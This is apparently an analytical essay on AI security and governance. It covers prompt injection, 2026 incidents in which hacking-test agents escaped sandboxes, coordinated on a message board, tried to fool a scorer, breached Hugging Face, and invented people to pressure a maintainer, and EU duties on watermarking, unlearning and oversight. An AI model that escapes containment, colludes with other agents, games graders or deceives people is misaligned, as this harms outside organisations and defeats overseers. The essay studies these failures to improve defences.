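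Microsoft had 144 days' notice before a researcher published an attack on its Copilot assistant. Instructions hidden in a Word document made Copilot copy them into other documents, where they could spread further. At publication, no fix covered the whole class of attack. Given the state of the research, that seems to reflect the difficulty of the problem more than neglect.

OWASP puts prompt injection first on its list of risks for applications built on language models, and model developers have largely accepted that it is partly their problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta contributed researchers to Dziemian and colleagues' contest, whose organisers gave each company the successful attacks on its own models. But VentureBeat found no attack success rates in Google's and Meta's model reports. It also warned against comparing the rates that other companies publish, because some come from known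 attacks and others from attackers who adapt. A hospital choosing an email assistant may therefore have no usable figure for its risk.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* describes how the forum's members, who are leading AI developers, would divide the work of securing agents. It calls this "a shared responsibility" and says developers have "ongoing work to do" on prompt injection. Deployers can isolate agents, restrict their access and monitor them, while users decide how much to trust them.

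The brief is less clear about the companies that supply tools and harnesses (a harness is the software that turns a model into an agent by managing its memory, tools and steps). It defines them but gives them no task in its list of roles, even though it later calls the harness a "natural control point" for monitoring and enforcement. It also doesn't name anyone to check that all the parts are safe together.

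Builders often assemble agents from parts whose makers are hard to identify. Many tools connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security software vendor Ox Security could find a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, a large software library. About two thirds of the servers ran on their publishers' own machines, where nobody else could verify the code.

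By late 2026, model developers have taken on the problem of making models resist injections, with researchers, budgets and recent results, but they have not solved it. Builders of single products such as Superhuman also control the routes by which data can leave those products, and can close a route when somebody reports it.

Often nobody is responsible for checking the assembled system. The model developer can't see which tools a customer will connect, a toolmaker can't see the customer's inbox, and the user can't inspect either. The deploying company is the natural candidate for the job because it can usually see the most and can refuse to connect the parts. David C advises organisations not to use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. To follow that advice, a company needs to give a named person the authority to say no before the assistant gets access to anyone's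 email.

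## Do security teams plan for a model that acts outside its instructions?

A prompt injection needs an attacker, but an agent can also go beyond its instructions on its own while looking for a way to finish its task. The leading AI companies had some defences against this by July 2026, but their staff had focused more on other uses of the models than on tests of hacking ability, where it was especially likely to happen. That month, agents in two such tests took action against outside organisations.

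### What a conventional threat model covers

A threat model describes what a security team is protecting, from whom, and how an attack might happen. For a company's payments system, the team is protecting money and customer records. Outside criminals might steal a password or exploit a bug, and insiders, such as employees, might abuse the access their jobs require. The team chooses controls for each threat, such as a rule that nobody can both create and approve a payment.

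The security team usually doesn't list the payments software itself as a threat. The software may have bugs, and an attacker may take it over, but otherwise the team trusts it to work as its programmers configured it.

Suppose a company gives an agent the job of matching invoices to supplier records and lets it edit the records. One invoice doesn't match, so the agent changes the supplier's record until it does. Nobody attacked the company, and the agent used valid credentials and had permission to make the edit. A system that checks logins and permissions wouldn't flag the edit, because it was wrong only in light of the job the agent was given.

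The agent resembles a dishonest insider, but some defences against insiders work less well on it. Fear of dismissal or prison may deter employees. They also find it risky to recruit accomplices, which is why requiring a second person's approval is a strong control. A second copy of the same model is a weaker check, because it may make the same mistake as the first or cooperate with it. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, or that attackers can pay attention to only a few things at once.

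### Identity and permissions for agents

Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, giving each account only the access its work requires. For agents, this suggests giving each one a separate identity, credentials that expire when the task ends and only the permissions the task needs. Separate identities let a security team see which agent did what and cut off one agent without stopping the rest. But they would not have prevented the invoice agent's edit, because an agent with permission to edit a record can make bad edits as well as good ones.

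Security experts have recognised the problem. When they ranked projects for *AI Security Priorities*, they put permission frameworks for agents third in importance and the study of "AI self-attacks", in which a system attacks the computers it runs on, fifth in cost-effectiveness.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began a security drive in April and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. It also blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. Anthropic acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers, on whose systems its models had broken rules.

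### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left out the filters and standing instructions it uses in its products. Instead, it relied on isolating each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer with no direct access to the internet.

The agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them reach an internal service that supplied it. Agents in earlier training runs had begun using the service in May to leave notes for one another. They didn't have to break in, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential, though nobody had intended them to use it for this.

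METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research learned at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI's plan for keeping agents apart assumed that an outside service would keep its users from communicating. As the three understand it, the service's maker had not specifically designed it to do that, and had apparently never promised that it would.

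In July the agents got past the isolation, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. METR counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and 700 in the attack. Most were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They expected it to check whether they had found their answers by the permitted method. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

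OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong on at least four occasions.

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders of incident response still did not know about the board on 5 July |
| 27 June | Responders investigated a scan of the internal network and traced it to ExploitGym agents, who were also using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
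| 5 July | After the software service failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, withdrew the shared credential from new work and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the runs that day and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The failure to act on 27 June seems more serious than the missed warnings, because the responders had correctly worked out what the agents were doing. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice to continue. Perhaps people expect a hacking test to set off alarms, so the responders considered the alert explained once they had traced it to the test.

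The researchers who ran the test relied on isolation, since they had removed the other safeguards. The on-call staff who let the test continue must have trusted either the remaining isolation or the agents' restraint. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and used them on many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

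Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them while responding to the breach.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it now requires reasoning monitors for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

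This rule could have made a difference on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03. Agents were reading 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems at 14:43, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. If the rule had applied to that alert, the pause would have come by about 12:33.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident. A page also does not help if the person who answers it lets the run continue, as happened in June.

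Before July, several groups at OpenAI each knew part of the problem, but the company had not made clear enough who should combine what they knew and act on it. In August, OpenAI was still writing rules on which teams must respond to a misbehaving model, who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. Once the rules are in force, someone will be responsible for this problem, but outsiders will have trouble telling whether they use their authority.

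### A test with the internet switched on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in which nothing escaped. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

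No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox, so a stronger sandbox would not have prevented these actions, but limits on what agents could do online might have. AISI used such limits in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind of evaluation. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

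AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. It explains that this easy precaution had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training, so the testers were relying on the developers' alignment work. AISI's security team eventually noticed the agents through its general monitoring of network traffic, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

### A failure of security or of alignment?

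These incidents can be read as failures of security engineering, since OpenAI's agents could reach a vulnerable service, they shared a credential, and staff left them running after an alarm. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. The incidents can also be read as failures of alignment, since the models should not have attacked anyone, however weak the controls were. OpenAI's report has separate chapters on the lessons for security and for alignment, and Anthropic also attributes its own models' incidents to failures of both.

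Both readings can be true, because harm requires an agent to attempt something and the controls to fail. If each of n agents has a chance a of attempting a breakout, and each attempt has a chance c of succeeding, the formula for repeated prompt injections applies, with ac in place of p:

P = 1 − (1 − ac)ⁿ

ExploitGym involved tens of thousands of agents. With invented values of a = 1 in 1,000, c = 1 in 100 and n = 20,000, P is about 18%. Making either a or c a hundred times smaller reduces P to about 0.2%. Alignment researchers could therefore have prevented most of this risk, and so could security engineers. (OpenAI's agents were not independent, since they shared what they learned, so one success made others more likely.)

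An investigator can find out how much the model and the environment each contributed by changing one and keeping the other the same. AISI's runs come close to changing only the model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models took none in 44. All of them had internet access, so the choice of model seems to matter a great deal. But most of the actions came from one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the nine runs aren't independent. The other models may also have been less capable rather than better behaved.

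In a more controlled comparison, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat, then put it through simulations based partly on the July incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but weaker evidence that Anthropic's released models are safe, since Mythos 5 did misbehave on the real internet.

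Other results show how much the environment matters. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI restored the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products, and its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. Impossible tasks also had a large effect. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore nearly 50 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task there as a solved one.

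Whoever builds a test is responsible for checking it for impossible tasks, which neither security engineers nor alignment researchers would naturally do. The builders may see a broken task as a flaw in the measurement rather than a danger. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm beforehand that every challenge can be solved. Impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation, though, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

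The agents' beliefs also matter. An agent that thinks it is attacking a simulation may only need better information, whereas one that knows its target is real and carries on has a worse fault. METR found that OpenAI's agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in, though some agents refused. AISI's evidence on this point is mixed. Anthropic suspects "motivated reasoning" in its own incidents, meaning that models told they were in a simulation explained away signs that they weren't. To test this, it is rerunning the models with small changes to the environment and examining their internal states.

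METR couldn't determine how much training and how much the safeguards were to blame, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded both subjects. Its investigators also couldn't run the main model. They had so much material that they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they admit that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, so they can repeat these comparisons without depending on the developer.

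### Is a model just untrusted code?

A security engineer might reply that none of this needs a new field. Web browsers run strangers' programs every day, cloud companies rent computers to customers they have no reason to trust, and virus researchers run malware on purpose. The people who do this work assume the code is hostile, isolate it, give it few privileges and watch what it does. A company can treat a model the same way, no matter how well its researchers have trained it.

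The reply is largely right about evaluations. OpenAI's fixes include virtual machines for risky code and two independent layers of network controls, and the company writes that security fundamentals remain as vital as ever. The reply also fits what happened on 27 June. A virus researcher would almost certainly stop a sample that began scanning the laboratory's network. OpenAI's staff knew how to contain hostile code but did not treat their own model as hostile.

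It is less convincing about agents at work. A company that buys an agent must give it enough access to answer email, change code and pay invoices, whereas a virus researcher doesn't need malware to do anything useful. Sandboxing the agent won't show whether its edit corrected an invoice record or falsified it. Someone has to compare the agent's actions with its task, and that person needs to understand how models go wrong as well as how attackers get in. Incident responders need some of the same knowledge, because an on-call engineer who knows only how human intruders behave may not see why it matters that agents are leaving each other notes.

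## Do AI laws require technical methods that do not yet work?

When lawmakers require companies to mark AI-generated text or erase someone's personal data, they usually assume that engineers will find a method that works. European law has at least four duties for which the available methods are unreliable. Some of these duties require a result, while others require only the best that current technology can do.

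Technical AI governance is the research field that works on such gaps. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines it as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. This work can show where a rule is needed, help lawmakers compare rules, and provide ways to enforce them. The paper's open problems include conducting reliable evaluations, verifying AI-generated content and making a model forget data, which match three of the four duties below. The list has no entry for human oversight, perhaps because oversight depends as much on people as on technology.

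*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), led by Neel Guha, examined American proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Guha and his colleagues doubted that these would work as well as their supporters hoped. Some of their objections were technical and others were institutional, such as a regulator's lack of capacity to carry them out. They also argued that many proposals didn't match the harm they were meant to prevent.

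Both studies appeared before most of the EU's AI Act applied. Since then, companies have started watermarking ordinary AI-generated text, but testing a model before its release has become harder.

### Marking what AI produces

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, and providers of systems already on the market have until 2 December to comply.

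The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) turns the legal requirement to mark AI-generated content into steps that companies can sign up to. Images, audio, video and formatted documents generally need both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short passages need no mark.

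In the signed metadata method described in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), the provider computes a short value, called a hash, from the image, stores it in the file with a note that AI made the image, and signs both with a private key. If anyone alters the image or the note, the signature no longer matches. But a valid signature doesn't show that the note was true, and many websites strip metadata from uploaded files. The Commission's code only encourages signatories that run social networks or search engines to preserve it. A provider can therefore meet all its obligations and the metadata may still be lost when somebody posts the image. This is partly why there is also a watermark, but Fritz found no technique that was a complete solution in every context.

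Text is harder to mark. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text belongs to a family of methods that began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

In Aaronson's scheme, the model gives each possible next token i a probability pᵢ. A secret key, combined with the preceding tokens, produces a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 for each candidate. The program then picks the token with the largest value of

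rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

Each token still has probability pᵢ of being picked, so a reader notices nothing. But the chosen tokens tend to have high values of r. When the program picks a token that had probability p, its r averages 1/(1 + p), compared with 1/2 in text written without the key. Anyone with the key can recompute the values of r and check whether their average is well above 1/2.

The average is 0.8 when p is 0.25, which is a strong signal, but it falls to 0.5 when p is 1, the same as in unmarked text. This kind of watermark is therefore hard to detect in a calculation, where usually only one next token is right. Detection also requires a passage long enough for the average to stand out from chance.

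OpenAI's tests of its own text watermark, textGrain, found that detection varied with a passage's length and subject, and with editing. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages on subjects such as psychology, when set to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake. The rates for mathematics were much lower. In a separate test on 400-token passages, editing had a large effect on detection.

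| Share of words replaced by synonyms | Passages in which the detector found the mark |
|---|---|
| None | about 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

The drop is steep, possibly because changing one word can remove the mark from several others. Suppose the numbers for each token depend on the four tokens before it. A token then keeps its mark only if it and those four are unchanged. Replacing 10% of tokens at random leaves the mark on about 59% (0.9 to the fifth power), and replacing 25% leaves it on about 24%.

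Even a small rate of false alarms matters when few of the texts are watermarked. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 are watermarked. At the rates above, if the watermarked essays were unedited, the detector would correctly flag 920 of them and wrongly flag 90 of the other 9,000. If students had replaced a quarter of the words in the watermarked essays, it would correctly flag only 170, and more than a third of all flags would be false. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more watermarked essays. According to a United Nations University explainer, false alarms on human writing are less likely than people tend to think.

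A correct detection can also mislead. Anthropic warns that text may carry Claude's mark because somebody used Claude to proofread or translate it. For now, OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations. Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU* (2026) reports that the method's limitations are part of the reason. The Commission's code allows this restriction until text detectors improve.

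Other governments require less where the methods are weakest. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, require visible labels and metadata labels but only encourage watermarks.

The large providers have clearly taken on the work of marking, since they are building watermarks and publishing results. But they can't mark everything, because the software that picks the tokens adds this kind of watermark, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave it out. It is also unclear how good a watermark has to be. The Commission's code lists synonyms and paraphrasing among the ordinary changes a marking system should withstand, but it doesn't set a minimum detection rate.

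### Erasing personal data from a model

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can in many circumstances require an organisation to erase their personal data, for instance after withdrawing consent. A company can easily delete a customer's record from a database, but a model trained on that record may still be able to repeat parts of it, and no single weight stores those parts.

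The company could retrain the model without the record, but this would be extremely expensive for a large model and absurd for a single request. Machine unlearning tries to get the same result more cheaply. Let A(D) be the model that a training method A produces from data D, let F be the data to forget, and let U be the unlearning procedure. Ideally, U would produce exactly the same range of models, with the same probabilities, as retraining on D without F. A weaker definition allows small differences, so that for any set S of possible models

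P(U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(A(D∖F) ∈ S) + δ

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the unlearned model from one that never saw the data.

Researchers can prove such bounds for some simple models, but generally not for large language models. They can also divide the data among, say, 20 small models, so that each request requires retraining only one of them. But developers of language models want one large model trained on all the data.

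For these models, researchers mostly have to test unlearning by asking the model about the deleted material. This test can be badly misleading. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested models after storing their weights with fewer digits, which people routinely do to save memory. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve general abilities, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before the rounding, and 83% after rounding to 4-bit precision. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often cancelled the change.

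A company can instead use an output filter to block answers about the person. This may be what the person wants in practice, but someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter.

It is also unsettled whether the law requires erasure from the weights at all. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous models. For other models, Article 17 of the GDPR is stricter than Article 50 of the AI Act, because the duty to erase has no exception for what is technically infeasible. The company is then clearly responsible for erasing the data, and many researchers are working on how to do it, but no method is reliable yet.

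### Overseeing high-risk systems

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as many used in hiring or border control, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

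People who know about automation bias can still be affected by it. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they thought came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%. The paid testers who supervised a coding agent for Anthropic did even worse, but they had little to lose, and professionals working on their own systems might be more careful.

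Whether an overseer helps depends on two numbers. Suppose a system is wrong in a share e of cases, the overseer corrects a share c of those errors, and the overseer wrongly changes a share f of the correct outputs. The final error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

so oversight reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f. With e = 5% and c = 20%, f has to be below about 1.05%. An overseer who catches one error in five but spoils even 2% of the good decisions makes the results worse.

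Article 14 doesn't expressly require anyone to measure c or f. A provider can point to a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and a deployer can point to its trained staff. Each has done its part, but it's possible that neither knows whether the overseers catch mistakes. This makes measuring oversight a much better candidate for an unowned problem than erasure. A deployer could measure it without new science by inserting known errors into the work and counting how many the overseers find, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans.

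Agents raise a problem besides inattentive overseers. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach to oversight doesn't suit systems designed to work largely without people. A company that had to check every step an agent took would lose most of the benefit of using it.

### Testing for systemic risk

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate the systemic risks.

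Companies have many such tests, but Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until the model is on the market.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked a random test above a random real conversation 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for chance. The study covers models from 2025, and it doesn't prove that a model that can recognize a test when asked also behaves differently during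 one.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good result is much weaker evidence of how it will act in real use. When none of n independent tests produces a failure, the true failure rate is usually taken to be below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 3,000 tests and no failures, that limit is 0.1%. But if the model recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well in those because it did, only the other 300 show how it would act in real use, and the limit rises to 1%. Testers don't know what share of the tests the model recognised, so they can't simply correct for it.

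A system can also do well in a test and badly elsewhere even if it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic let Claude run a vending machine in its office. An improved version did much better there, but when it ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

In July, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, told companies that analysing how people use a released model can complement pre-release tests, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). This monitoring catches faults that laboratory tests miss, but only once people are exposed to them, and it doesn't cover copies of an open-weight model.

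Providers, the AI Office and many researchers work on evaluation, so this problem is not neglected. But a law that requires testing may encourage people to treat a passed test as proof of safety, which no current test can provide.

### Can a law create the method it needs?

Supporters of early duties can reply that lawmakers shouldn't wait for a working method, because a legal duty can make engineers develop one. The usual example of this "technology-forcing" law is the American limit on car exhaust. In 1970, Congress required new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by the 1975 models. Manufacturers said they didn't have the technology to do this in time, and they won delays that pushed the full limits back to around 1980. But most 1975 models had catalytic converters, which few people would have paid for voluntarily.

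Several things helped make the car pollution limits work. Regulators could put a car on rollers, run the engine and measure the grams of pollution per mile, so a manufacturer couldn't meet the limit by describing its procedures. Engineers had already worked on catalysts, and the main task was to make them cheap and durable. Catalytic converters also depended on unleaded petrol, because lead ruined them, and car makers didn't control what filling stations sold. The Environmental Protection Agency therefore required larger stations to offer unleaded petrol before the 1975 models went on sale.

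A legal requirement can fail if a product behaves differently when it is tested. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised when a diesel car was being tested and reduced its emissions only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Outside researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions in normal driving. Volkswagen's engineers cheated on purpose, whereas an AI model may learn to treat tests differently without anyone intending it. Both problems call for a similar remedy, which is to take measurements in ordinary use as well.

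Watermarking is the best recent case for technology-forcing in AI. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI decided against watermarking ChatGPT's text in 2024, after a survey in which almost 30% of users said they would use the service less if it did. By October 2026, OpenAI had developed textGrain, which it says matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, and was preparing to use it in the EU. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises to mark content worldwide from models launched since the legal requirement began. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) attributes these changes to regulation.

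Watermarking is older than the duty, since the idea dates from 2022 and Google DeepMind published a working system in 2024. Companies mainly lacked a reason to use it when their competitors didn't, and the law gave them one. The law has also produced a great deal of public information about how well watermarks work.

The GDPR is a less encouraging example. Article 17 has applied since 2018 and has inspired much of the research on unlearning, but there is still no reliable method for large language models. Legal duties seem to work quickly when companies have a method but don't want to pay for it, and slowly or not at all when nobody knows how to comply.

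### Who decides what "state of the art" means?

Lawmakers know that technology changes, so they seldom name a method. Article 50 refers instead to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which someone still has to determine. A clause like this makes the requirement stricter as methods improve, and it doesn't punish a company for failing to do the impossible. But it can weaken the incentive to improve, because a company that publishes a much better method may raise the standard it has to meet.

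For most products in the EU, the law sets a goal and harmonised standards supply the technical details. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the standards, and the Commission publishes a reference to each one it accepts. Regulators then presume that a company which follows the standard complies with the law. If no suitable standard appears, the Commission can write its own specifications.

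This brings in engineers who understand the products. But those who know the most often work for the companies that will have to comply, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry involvement could weaken the constraints on agents. Choosing how many errors an overseer may miss is partly a decision about how much harm to accept, and a committee of engineers has no special authority to make it.

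For the marking duty, by contrast, the European Commission says six independent experts appointed by its AI Office led the drafting of the code and consulted interested parties three times. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply.

Most of the tests are not independent, although the experts were. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the code sets out how companies should comply before common evaluation standards exist, so companies will at first rely on tests they design themselves. Regulators can review these tests, and companies may invite outside experts to help but don't have to. OpenAI reported its figures candidly, but regulators have no agreed number to compare them with. The AI Office is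 the natural body to fill this gap because it can endorse a benchmark. The European Commission planned two task forces for September 2026, partly to advance the state of the art.

### Why the EU delayed its high-risk duties

The delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties is a useful test of whether the law required methods that did not yet work. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The duties now begin in December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, 16 months later than planned, and in August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, a year later than planned.

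The Commission's main reason for the delay was that CEN and CENELEC had not finished the harmonised standards by April 2025, as it had asked. Many member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission argued that companies would face higher costs than lawmakers had intended if they had to comply without standards or guidance. The heads of more than 40 European companies had also pressed for a delay, asking in July 2025 for a two-year pause.

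These reasons support only part of the claim that the law needs methods that don't exist. The Commission said that documents and institutions were missing, and those responsible for them were behind schedule. It did not say that human oversight fails in experiments, which would have been a reason to change the oversight duty rather than postpone it. A standard that describes screens, training and stop buttons could be finished in time without solving automation bias.

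The Omnibus treated the marking duty differently from the high-risk duties, even though the methods for marking were also immature and the guidance was also late. The code appeared only in June 2026, and Garina notes that the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 were still a draft on 24 June, less than six weeks before the duty began. Weil's *Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes the Commission's initial proposal to pause the duty until February 2027. Only systems already on the market got more time, and only until December 2026. Companies then produced watermarks within months that worked but were fragile. This shows that a missing standard is not always a good reason to wait, though it doesn't prove that the high-risk duties could also have started on time, because they are broader and apply to many smaller organisations.

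### When does an early duty help?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. When a legal duty depends on an immature method, acting early is much less risky if an outsider can measure the result, because the company then has to improve that result. If nobody can measure it, the company's easiest response is to produce documents.

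| Duty | What an outsider could measure | What a company might show instead |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | How often a detector finds the mark after ordinary editing | That it has installed a watermark |
| Erasure | Whether the data reappear after someone compresses or retrains the model | That the model refuses to discuss the person |
| Oversight | How many planted errors the overseers catch, and how many correct outputs they spoil | Training records and a stop button |
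| Systemic risk | Behaviour in real use, and in tests that the model can't recognise | A report of the tests it passed |

A duty imposed before the technology is ready must also fall on someone who can carry it out. Providers can improve a watermark, but they can't stop a social network from stripping metadata. Lawmakers would have to require the networks themselves to keep it, much as the Environmental Protection Agency placed requirements directly on petrol stations. For erasure, the law might do more good by funding research and requiring companies to disclose how well their unlearning works than by threatening penalties for failing to do the impossible.

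The people writing the oversight standards have the best opportunity to prevent companies from complying only on paper. The delay gives them until December 2027 to require deployers to plant errors and report how many their overseers catch. If the standards require only screens, warnings and training, every company could comply without anyone finding out whether its overseers notice the system's errors.

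## What happened when AI companies and an outside tester relied on each other for containment?

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computers during hacking tests. The tests ran in environments built by Irregular, the Israeli security company whose staff helped write *AI Security Priorities*. The environments were connected to the internet when they should not have been, and neither Irregular nor its customers noticed for months.

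The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and find hidden information. Anthropic's models attacked real targets with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems.

### From the first breach to the last disclosure

Irregular says the breaches at all four companies were part of the same issue, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026). The timeline below also draws on Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's later accounts, and a letter from US Congress member Casar (2026) to Anthropic's chief executive.

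| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
| June | An internal Anthropic research model breaks into a company's application |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Irregular |
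| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its records, stops its hacking tests and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and starts contacting the affected organisations |
| Late July | Irregular tells the developers concerned |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three incidents |
| By 7 August | OpenAI and Meta confirm incidents of their own |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
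| September | Anthropic discloses the January incident, and Google confirms its own |

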